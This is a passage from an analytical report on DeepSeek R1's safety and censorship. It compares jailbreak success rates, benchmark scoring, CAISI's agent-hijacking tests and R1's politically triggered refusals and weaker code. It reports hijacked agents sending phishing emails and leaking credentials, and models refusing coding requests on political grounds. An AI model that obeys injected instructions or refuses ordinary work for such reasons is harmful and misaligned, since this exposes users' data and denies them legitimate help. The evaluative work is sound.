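DeepSeek also writes that the two reasoning models, R1 and o1, depend more heavily on filters than the other models do. It measured this for R1. For o1, it could see only that the service refused 79.8% of the jailbreak prompts, and could not tell whether the model or a filter refused them.

### The public benchmarks

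DeepSeek also compared the models on six public safety benchmarks. It took the scores for four of them from HELM, an independent leaderboard, and ran the other two, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, itself. With its filter, R1 averaged 95.0%, slightly above Claude's 94.6% and o1's 93.6%. DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models.

These averages don't distinguish the models well, because every model scored between 92% and 100% on the four HELM benchmarks. One of the four, BBQ, tests for social bias in a model's answers, not whether it refuses to help with a crime.

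The average for bare R1, 85.9%, is also less informative than it looks. (It has nothing to do with the 85.9% unsafe rate under jailbreaks; the two numbers happen to match.) DeepSeek gives a separate score for the bare model on HarmBench only. The average works out if one puts that score together with the same five scores as before:

$$\frac{97.5 + 96.6 + 96.2 + 95.3 + 94.8 + 35.0}{6} \approx 85.9$$

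So five of the six scores are identical in the filtered and unfiltered averages. That would be fine if the filter made no difference on those five, but DeepSeek doesn't show this.

On the benchmarks it ran, DeepSeek counted every refusal by a filter as safe. This is reasonable for a request for help building a bomb, but it hides how often the filter keeps users from getting an answer. On DeepSeek's own questions, where it counted refusals separately, the filter raised R1's refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%.

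The multilingual test, for which DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, has a milder version of the problem. DeepSeek awarded five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, so a program that refused everything would get 80%. That is higher than the scores for R1 without its filter (74.2%) and GPT-4o (75.2%), but lower than those for R1 with its filter (85.9%) and Claude (88.3%). The test does show that R1 had no glaring weakness in any one language, as it scored at least 60% in all 50.

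### Does copyright explain the HarmBench score?

Without its filter, R1 got its lowest safety score, 35.0%, on HarmBench. V3 scored 67.0% without its filter, GPT-4o 72.7% and o1 84.0%. With the filter, R1 scored 89.3%. DeepSeek attributes the low score to R1's poor performance on intellectual property. For example, when asked for the lyrics of a well-known song, R1 tries to supply them, which counts as unsafe on HarmBench.

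If this were the whole story, the 35% would be much less worrying. But 100 of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours concern copyright, so they can account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost. Suppose R1 failed every one of them. The other 40 points must then come from the remaining three quarters of the test:

$$\frac{65 - 25}{75} \approx 53\%$$

If DeepSeek used the full set of 400, R1 responded unsafely to at least half of the requests unrelated to copyright.

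DeepSeek's table contains a better explanation, which its commentary omits. With the chain of thought hidden, bare R1 scored 58.0% instead of 35.0%, so 23 of the 65 lost points come from cases where the answer alone was acceptable but the chain was not. With the chain hidden, R1 is only nine points behind V3, and copyright could explain a gap of that size. Applied to the hidden-chain score, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 23% unsafe on the requests unrelated to copyright, which is consistent with the 30% that Marjanović and colleagues found on the parts of HarmBench they used, which excluded copyright.

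The relevant score depends on whether users see the chain of thought. R1 shows it by default, so someone running an unmodified copy would get a score closer to 35%. A company that hides it from customers gets 58% with almost no effort.

DeepSeek used GPT-4o as the judge because it found that a relatively small judge model, Llama 2 13B, gave unreliable results on HarmBench. All of these scores are therefore comparable with each other, but not necessarily with HarmBench results from elsewhere.

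### Praise for the wrong model

DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour and about moral and ethical issues, and that it is average on discrimination and on harmful behaviour such as self-harm, threats and privacy violations. The unsafe rates on direct requests, in percent, were as follows:

| Category | R1, bare | R1 with filter | GPT-4o | o1 |
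|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 7.2 |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 28.9 | 6.6 | 22.5 | 12.3 |
| Harmful behaviour | 32.5 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 5.0 |
| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 8.8 |

Without its filter, R1 did worse on illegal behaviour than any other model in the comparison. Judging by the percentages, this category had 440 questions, and R1 answered 127 of them unsafely. DeepSeek's ranking of the four categories makes sense only for R1 with its filter, which has its lowest unsafe rates in illegal behaviour and ethics, but the commentary doesn't make this clear. Someone who reads it before downloading R1 could easily conclude that the unfiltered model handles illegal behaviour well.

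In the paper's main text, Guo and colleagues describe R1's safety without the filter as "generally at a moderate level" and comparable with GPT-4o's. This is fair for direct requests and for the multilingual test. It's hard to reconcile with the jailbreak test, where R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o, or with HarmBench, where its safety score was less than half of GPT-4o's.

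To its credit, DeepSeek admits in the same statement that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more feasible. Few of the outside testers had tried to measure the effect of reasoning on feasibility.

### Risks that DeepSeek did not report on

The tests in DeepSeek's safety report all check whether R1 will produce unsafe content, but none measures how much that content would help someone cause harm. The report has no test of whether R1 can find and exploit software flaws, or whether it can guide an amateur through the difficult steps of making a biological weapon. It also has no tests for loss of control, such as whether R1 deceives its operators or resists shutdown.

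Some of the questions do cover these subjects. Cybercrime is listed under illegal behaviour, so it probably had 40 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. A model could refuse all 40 and still be capable of hacking once jailbroken, or answer them all without giving the user anything a search engine wouldn't.

The gap in DeepSeek's published testing is consistent with the risks the company listed. Stanford CRFM found that DeepSeek's public disclosures named hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. Most of these are concerns for a company responsible for what its chatbot says to the public.

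DeepSeek's published tests omit two other risks that the company knew about. Guo and colleagues warn that people can use further training to remove R1's safeguards, but report no attempt to measure how easy this is. The report also contains nothing on agent hijacking. DeepSeek lists R1's inability to use tools as a limitation, which might justify the omission, but Stanford CRFM notes that DeepSeek's own list of software compatible with its models includes several frameworks for building agents.

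The jailbreak test is also limited because its 2,232 templates were fixed in advance. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, calls the paper's safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that all of it is static, whereas real attackers look for new methods. This hardly matters for bare R1, which failed 85.9% of the time even against fixed templates. It matters more for the filter, whose good results depend on recognising attacks. Outsiders can't easily check those results because the data DeepSeek released with the paper contain training samples but not the safety questions.

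DeepSeek may have tested for some of these risks without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had completed an internal evaluation of "frontier" risks. Chang and Hsiao could not establish what the evaluation covered or when it took place, and DeepSeek did not comment. The company later named cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and loss of control as key risks in a written policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* dates that policy to December 2026, nearly two years after R1's release.

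## What did the US government's evaluation find?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its safety figures for DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, thirteen days after DeepSeek's own appeared in Nature. Under a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model that CAISI found most secure answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which DeepSeek had left out of its safety report.

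A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complains that the department also published its later assessments of Chinese models late. For most of 2025, people deciding whether to use R1 had neither DeepSeek's safety results nor the government's.

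### Which models CAISI tested, and how it ran them

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models across 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1, released that August. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss had published weights, as the DeepSeek models did.

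The best American model did better than V3.1 on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also tested how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Apart from the original R1, the models were close in age. Anthropic released Opus 4 within a week of R1-0528, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and gpt-oss in the same month as V3.1. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week the results came out.

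*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the vendors' online services. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three. CAISI described its practice more fully in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese developer. In that assessment, it ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filter. It accessed the American models through their developers' services and left the public safeguards on for the safety tests. It warned that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

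If CAISI worked the same way in 2025, it was comparing DeepSeek's models alone with OpenAI's and Anthropic's complete systems. The tests did not include DeepSeek's risk control system, a filter that DeepSeek says cut R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. CAISI's 94% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a user of DeepSeek's website would have seen.

It is a better guide for the many people who download the model or use another company's unfiltered copy. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts.

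### Jailbreaks

The subjects of CAISI's malicious requests included harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. Their purpose was plain, so a charitable reading of the user's motives could not explain why a model answered them. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's "most secure model", which implies that the original R1 and V3.1 did no better than its 94%.

Ticong gives slightly different figures, with DeepSeek producing detailed harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%. Those ranges may describe particular models or subjects. The former official writes in Just Security that one DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with hacking or online fraud, such as taking over webcams or running romance scams. Similar American models refused almost all of them.

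The gpt-oss result counts against the obvious explanation for such a wide gap, that the American companies had filters and DeepSeek's bare models did not. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models assisted with most of the malicious requests and that the American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, did not. If the 8% is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and it reached that figure only if the other three answered none. OpenAI had evidently trained refusals into downloadable weights that held up against this jailbreak, much as Alibaba apparently had with Qwen2.5.

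The significance of the 8% figure depends on how CAISI chose the 2025 jailbreak, which NIST describes only as "a common jailbreaking technique". A careful developer has probably seen and trained against a widely known jailbreak, so using the same one on every model would partly measure which developers keep up with published attacks. A fairer method is to try many jailbreaks on each model and keep whichever works best, as a real attacker would. CAISI did this in its GLM-5.2 assessment, where it picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.

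This hardly matters for DeepSeek, because a better attack could add at most six points to 94%. The American figure could rise much further. Cisco's automated attack, for example, had worked on GPT-4o 86% of the time. Cisco's researchers later tested eight open-weight models, including V3.1 and the smaller version of gpt-oss, for *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025). Attacks spread over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, so a model that refuses a well-known jailbreak may still comply during a longer conversation.

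The 94% rate, like the earlier success rates, doesn't measure how useful the answers were. By 2026 CAISI was also scoring how much relevant detail each answer contained.

### Hijacked agents

For the hijacking test, CAISI used a public framework called AgentDojo. The tester gives an agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, such as handling the user's email, and hides an instruction in something the agent has to read. If the agent carries out the hidden instruction, the attack has worked. CAISI had earlier extended the framework with phishing and code-execution tasks. In a post about that work, NIST advised testers to report results for each task as well as an average, and to try each attack more than once.

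NIST found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed the user's login credentials to the attacker.

A twelvefold difference is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The results for individual tasks suggest that the DeepSeek rates were high. Ticong reports that the original R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports phishing emails in 48% of attempts to hijack V3.1, and in none for the leading American model. Both are secondhand accounts of CAISI's report, but they are roughly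 consistent with the twelvefold average.

The American agents did what the attacker wanted less often, even though they were more capable than DeepSeek's. Ticong gives GPT-5 74% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against 40% for V3.1. A weaker agent should be more likely to fail at the attacker's task, so the difference in ability probably made DeepSeek's models look somewhat safer than they were.

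The factor of 12 is relative to what CAISI called "frontier" models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were the strongest closed models in the study. It does not cover gpt-oss. CAISI found that gpt-oss matched or exceeded the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so it may have been no better than R1-0528 at resisting hijacking. A company choosing between open-weight models for an agent might therefore gain little by picking the American one. On jailbreaks, gpt-oss's results were clearly closer to those of the other American models than to DeepSeek's. Weak resistance to jailbreaks therefore looks like a problem with DeepSeek's training in particular, but vulnerability to hijacking may have been common among open models at the time.

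DeepSeek's filter would probably not have closed this gap, since its keyword check looks at the user's message, which is harmless in a hijacking.

The American models were not fully safe from hijacking either. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. Users of a weaker model are therefore also exposed to attacks developed for stronger ones.

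### Measurement and advocacy

The evaluation had a political purpose from the start. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations "as appropriate". This instruction appears in a passage on free speech and ideological bias, next to an instruction for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

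Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a victory. In the statement NIST published with them, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own text is much more careful. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes CAISI's disclaimers that including models in the evaluation does not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that the measurements have known "methodological limitations".

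The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, a developer who makes uncensored versions of open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, but he objects to what CAISI left out and how the government used the result.

Some of Hartford's points are good. CAISI built some of its benchmarks privately, so outsiders cannot rerun them. It tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias. It also left out Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, which Hartford thinks would have done badly as well. In Cisco's January test, attacks had succeeded against Llama 3.1 on 96% of behaviours. He goes too far in saying that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since it included gpt-oss, but the selection was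 narrow. All four "U.S. models" came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and MeriTalk notes that xAI's Grok was missing too. CAISI's results support a claim about two American companies, but not Lutnick's statement about the whole country.

Hartford also argues that the government failed to distinguish the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers in China from the use of downloaded weights, which don't send data anywhere. He is right about the weights, and he says that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in them. But the hijacking result still matters, because an agent running entirely on its owner's machine can have access to email and passwords, and a stranger's message could cause it to send them out.

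People who wanted tougher policy on China also sometimes described the findings imprecisely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' brief *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) used the evaluation to argue for broader export controls. It says testers could make DeepSeek's models comply with "overtly malicious user queries" such as stealing passwords or running malware, but those results came from hijacking tests, in which the user made no such request. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood hoping that the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

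Readers can check the main safety finding without trusting CAISI, which is the best reply to the charge of propaganda. AgentDojo, DeepSeek's weights and many jailbreaks are public, so a sceptic with enough hardware could run a similar test. DeepSeek had in effect already done so, and it reported that R1 without the filter failed on most jailbreak prompts, even though it had every reason to make R1 look good. Politics may have determined which countries' models CAISI examined and what Lutnick said about them, but it can't explain why DeepSeek got nearly the same result.

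### Other governments

Most other governments that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 restricted its app and did not test its model. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app ten days after R1's release because DeepSeek had not adequately explained what it did with Italians' personal data. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads from February to April. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. These restrictions did not affect people running the weights on their own machines. Britain had a well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute, but according to Just Security it published only on American systems until 2026.

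### The three jailbreak tests side by side

Cisco, DeepSeek and CAISI used different requests, attacks and ways of counting, and CAISI's 94% is for a later version of R1, so ranking their results means little. But in every test where no filter intervened, DeepSeek's model complied at least 85% of the time, while the most resistant American models did so at most 26% of the time. Only DeepSeek tested R1 with its filter on. It is unclear whether any filter was running in Cisco's test, but if one was, it blocked nothing.

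| Tester | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's filter | Test set | Jailbreak success | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1 | Unclear | 50 HarmBench behaviours, automated attack | 100% | o1-preview 26% |
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | R1 | Off | DeepSeek's 1,120 questions with jailbreak templates | 85.9% | o1 12.1% |
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | R1 | On | Same questions and templates | 4.3% | o1 12.1% |
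| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | Off | Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | 94% | US reference models 8% |

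## What does R1 censor, and where is the censorship built in?

R1 would not explain the background of Taiwan's independence movement when asked directly, though it helped with most harmful requests once a tester applied a jailbreak. A filter on DeepSeek's website and app does some of this censorship. The rest is built into the model's weights, so it also affects people who run R1 on their own machines.

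### Stock answers, refusals and vanishing text

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored. R1 responded to 97.3% of them with a stock answer that repeated the Chinese government's position without addressing the question. On Taiwan, for example, it wrote that the island "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and predicted reunification under the Communist Party. It refused outright to answer the other 2.7%, including one about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989.

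Both types are easy to spot. R1 normally writes a chain of thought before it answers, but in these cases it left the chain empty and went straight to the stock text.

On DeepSeek's own service, an answer can also disappear while the user is reading it. Intelligibberish's *The Invisible Censor* (2026) describes asking about Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison. The answer vanished mid-sentence and was replaced by a line saying the subject was beyond DeepSeek's "current scope". This roughly fits DeepSeek's risk control system, which can retract an exchange and whose standards include "Local Policies". Other Chinese chatbots do similar things. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), report that Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some prompts by suggesting a change of subject and erasing the whole conversation.

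### Running R1 without DeepSeek's filter

If R1 still censors its answers when a tester runs the downloaded weights or uses a copy that another company hosts, the censorship is almost certainly in the weights.

Naseh and colleagues found that it does. As far as they know, R1 was the first model to censor political subjects even when run locally, whereas earlier Chinese chatbots had mostly done so on their websites. They then put the same 10,030 questions to several related models:

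| Model | Relation to R1 | Censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model built on the same base model | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs | 0.15–0.30% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba's own reasoning model | 0.13% (refusals only) |

The comparison is somewhat biased against R1, because Naseh and colleagues had kept only questions that R1 censored. But when they wrote new questions on 96 sensitive subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on each of 86 subjects, so the selection can't explain most of the gap.

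Most of R1's censorship probably comes from the later training that turned its base model into R1. V3 shares that base model, so if R1 had simply learned the official line from Chinese websites, V3 should repeat it about as often, but it repeats it less. DeepSeek attributed R1's low score on a Chinese factual test mainly to refusals that R1 learned in safety training, which is consistent with this explanation.

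The distilled models hardly censor at all, even though DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues tested whether censorship can survive distillation by adding stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and training a small Qwen model on it. Thirty such answers were enough to make the model censor 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little effect on its mathematics and science scores. DeepSeek's distillation set must therefore have contained very few political examples for its size. The small Qwen model also began to censor other Chinese political subjects and sometimes skipped its chain of thought on ordinary science questions.

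QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the questions when run locally, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Alibaba seems to have relied mainly on a service-level filter, while DeepSeek also trained the censorship into the model. So a Chinese company could release a reasoning model in early 2025 without training censorship into it as DeepSeek did.

### How much does R1 censor?

The first widely quoted figure for R1's censorship was 85% of 1,360 prompts on subjects such as Taiwan, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, sent the prompts to a copy of R1 outside DeepSeek's own service and counted an answer as censored if it had no chain of thought (Webster, *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*). Most of the remaining 15% of prompts were not specific enough to China to trigger a stock answer.

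Many of Promptfoo's prompts ask for help with something illegal or dangerous, such as getting around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages. A cautious model might refuse these for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. When Naseh and colleagues tested 1,156 prompts from what appears to be the same set on OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it refused about 83% of them. R1's stock answers still point to political censorship, since a refusal based on legality wouldn't need to promote national unity. But the 85% figure is weak evidence of how R1 handles ordinary political questions.

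R1's refusals are also inconsistent. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* reports that testers got a detailed answer to one of the prompts that had produced a stock refusal for Promptfoo.

Naseh and colleagues designed their own question set to avoid the problem of harmful prompts. They took their subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. About 90% of the questions came from posts on Reddit and Twitter. The researchers dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or a small Llama model flagged as unsafe, which left questions that only R1 treated as problematic.

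In their test with 30 fresh questions per subject, R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the 96 subjects. Its lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of 1958. When they translated the 10,030 English questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. But R1 censored nothing when they asked it to summarise or translate texts on the same subjects, including the deleted articles. It had apparently learned to react to direct questions rather than to the subjects themselves.

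CAISI ran a narrower test of whether models repeat inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to Daily Security Review, it asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated these narratives four times as often as the American ones. The gap is modest in absolute terms. Ticong gives rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

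R1-0528 was stricter than the original R1. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the nonprofit SpeechMap showing that it was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released. CAISI later tested it with a larger set of questions, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the official talking points. That figure can't be compared with V3.1's 12% because the question set had changed.

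Pan and Xu's study, in the peer-reviewed journal PNAS Nexus, compares more developers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, and aimed for 100 separate conversations with each. They drew the subjects from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. The other Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, and the American models' from 0% to 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao are nearby.

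Pan and Xu list DeepSeek without a version. They used the developers' online interfaces, so their figures don't show whether refusals came from the model's weights or from a filter. They also counted a response as a refusal only if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". R1's usual stock answer is a long paragraph with no apology, so this method would miss it. That probably explains much of the gap between their 36% and the rates near 100% in Naseh and colleagues' test.

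R1's political slant also appears when questions are less direct. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with o3-mini-high on 1,200 reasoning questions based on Chinese-language news, each asked in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. GPT-4o scored the answers and people checked them. R1's answers contained substantially more state propaganda and more hostility to the United States. o3-mini-high's answers contained some propaganda but almost no hostility to the United States.

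### Political words in a coding prompt

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a group or place that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though the mention was irrelevant to the task.

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full R1 from its weights, with no filter. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. It ran each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the code for security flaws, and its verdicts were 91% accurate when checked against a human's on a sample of 85.

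When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 19% without that description. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Each description produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 more vulnerable programs than the baseline rate would give. If R1's true rate were 19% throughout, the number of vulnerable programs in a batch of 250 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

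$$\sqrt{250 \times 0.19 \times 0.81} \approx 6.2$$

An excess of 20 is more than three standard deviations, which would be very rare for a description picked in advance but considerably less rare for the worst of 120. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant effects for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), which is better evidence than one example. Its post doesn't give the overall rates for these topics, so the size of these effects is less certain than their existence.

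R1 also refused 45% of the coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In these cases, R1 still wrote a chain of thought, often planning the program in detail and sometimes including snippets of code, before it apologised and refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". This differs from the empty chains that Naseh and colleagues found, so R1 may have learned to censor in more than one way.

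CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code and suggests that the effect is accidental. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and this association may then have affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen something like this in other models. They call it emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm its explanation.

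CrowdStrike's results for the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 complicate the explanation. That model often showed even larger effects, yet Naseh and colleagues found almost no political censorship in it. If both results hold, whatever degrades the code can pass from R1 to another model without the stock answers and refusals. The cause might be negative associations or something more mundane, such as both models predicting lower-quality code in certain settings.

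### What Chinese rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since August 2023 to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy, intellectual property and people's physical and mental health. Article 4 does not name biological weapons or hacking, though other laws it refers to may cover them.

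The Measures regulate services and exempt research that doesn't reach the mainland public. On that reading, DeepSeek could have published uncensored weights and filtered only its website and app. But two other provisions push providers to build censorship into the model itself. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to correct the problem through steps such as further training, and the other provision is in the technical standard that accompanies the Measures.

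TC260, a government standards committee, published the first version of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) eleven months before R1 came out. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the draft listed 31 security risks and required developers to reject any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content. The 2025 national standard of the same name requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. It defines that output as what the model produces before any other processing, so a website filter doesn't help a company meet the target. It also requires providers to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

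The national standard took effect in November 2025, too late to govern R1's training. But it grew out of the 2024 document, and DeepSeek is listed among the organisations that drafted it, so the company knew what regulators wanted.

Chinese law requires much more than political obedience, but regulators appear to care most about politics. Pan and Xu cite research from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that China's internet regulator sent teams to audit models and that these audits focused heavily on politically sensitive questions. Services must register before opening to the public, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* counts 611 that had done so by November 2025.

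Pan and Xu also tried to rule out more innocent explanations for the censorship. If Chinese training data were the main cause, a model should censor far more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply weaker, they should also do badly on the 30 less sensitive questions in the set, but the gap mostly closed on those questions. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in the study from before the Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu call this evidence suggestive. ChatGLM, for instance, was developed at a university, which might also explain why it refused less.

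### R1 1776

R1 was an excellent free model apart from its censorship, so developers had a reason to try removing it. Within weeks of R1's release, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the model and published the result as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that R1 1776 reasoned as well as the original.

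R1 1776 gave no stock answers or refusals on the 10,030 questions, but its answers were not always true. On a sample of 600 questions, Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 with a jailbreak. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate, and they preferred the original R1's 58% and 62.5% of the time. In one answer, R1 1776 falsely claimed that the dissident Qin Yongmin was a student leader at Tiananmen and that he co-wrote Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. Perplexity's training may have taught the model to write confidently about dissidents without giving it more facts about them. The margin may not be fully reliable, because Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method and AI judges make mistakes.

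Their jailbreak recovered full answers to 97.9% of the censored questions without changing any weights, so R1 still has most of the information it withholds. DeepSeek trained it not to give these answers, and the empty chains of thought suggest that the censorship usually takes effect before R1 starts to reason about the question. Because the knowledge is intact, the censorship is relatively easy to remove. Webster had already called it crude and guessed that DeepSeek did the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities.

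### Did DeepSeek choose political refusals over other ones?

DeepSeek evidently knew how to train refusals, so if R1 helped with cybercrime but refused to discuss Tiananmen, the obvious inference is that the company cared more about censoring Tiananmen than about preventing cybercrime.

R1 censored almost all of Naseh and colleagues' political questions when asked directly, but it gave harmful answers to 30% of Marjanović and colleagues' direct requests and 48% of Zhou and colleagues'. The contrast is sharper in English. R1's political censorship worked very well in English, but Ying and colleagues found its refusals of harmful requests much weaker there than in Chinese. DeepSeek either trained the political refusals in English too or trained them strongly enough in Chinese that they carried over. R1-0528 fits the same pattern. It was stricter on politics than any earlier DeepSeek model but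 still did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak test.

But political censorship is probably easier to teach than safety, so the same effort may not have been enough to make R1 safe. A question about Taiwan or Xi Jinping nearly always contains a recognizable name, and 30 examples were enough to make a small model censor one such subject. Harmful requests have no such marker. A question about a toxic chemical might come from a poisoner or a worried parent, and a developer has to teach the model to tell them apart without making it useless to the parent.

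R1's political refusals were also no harder to bypass than its other refusals. A jailbreak got past them almost every time, and they didn't apply to summaries or translations. So they are not evidence that DeepSeek had a way to make refusals robust and used it only for politics.

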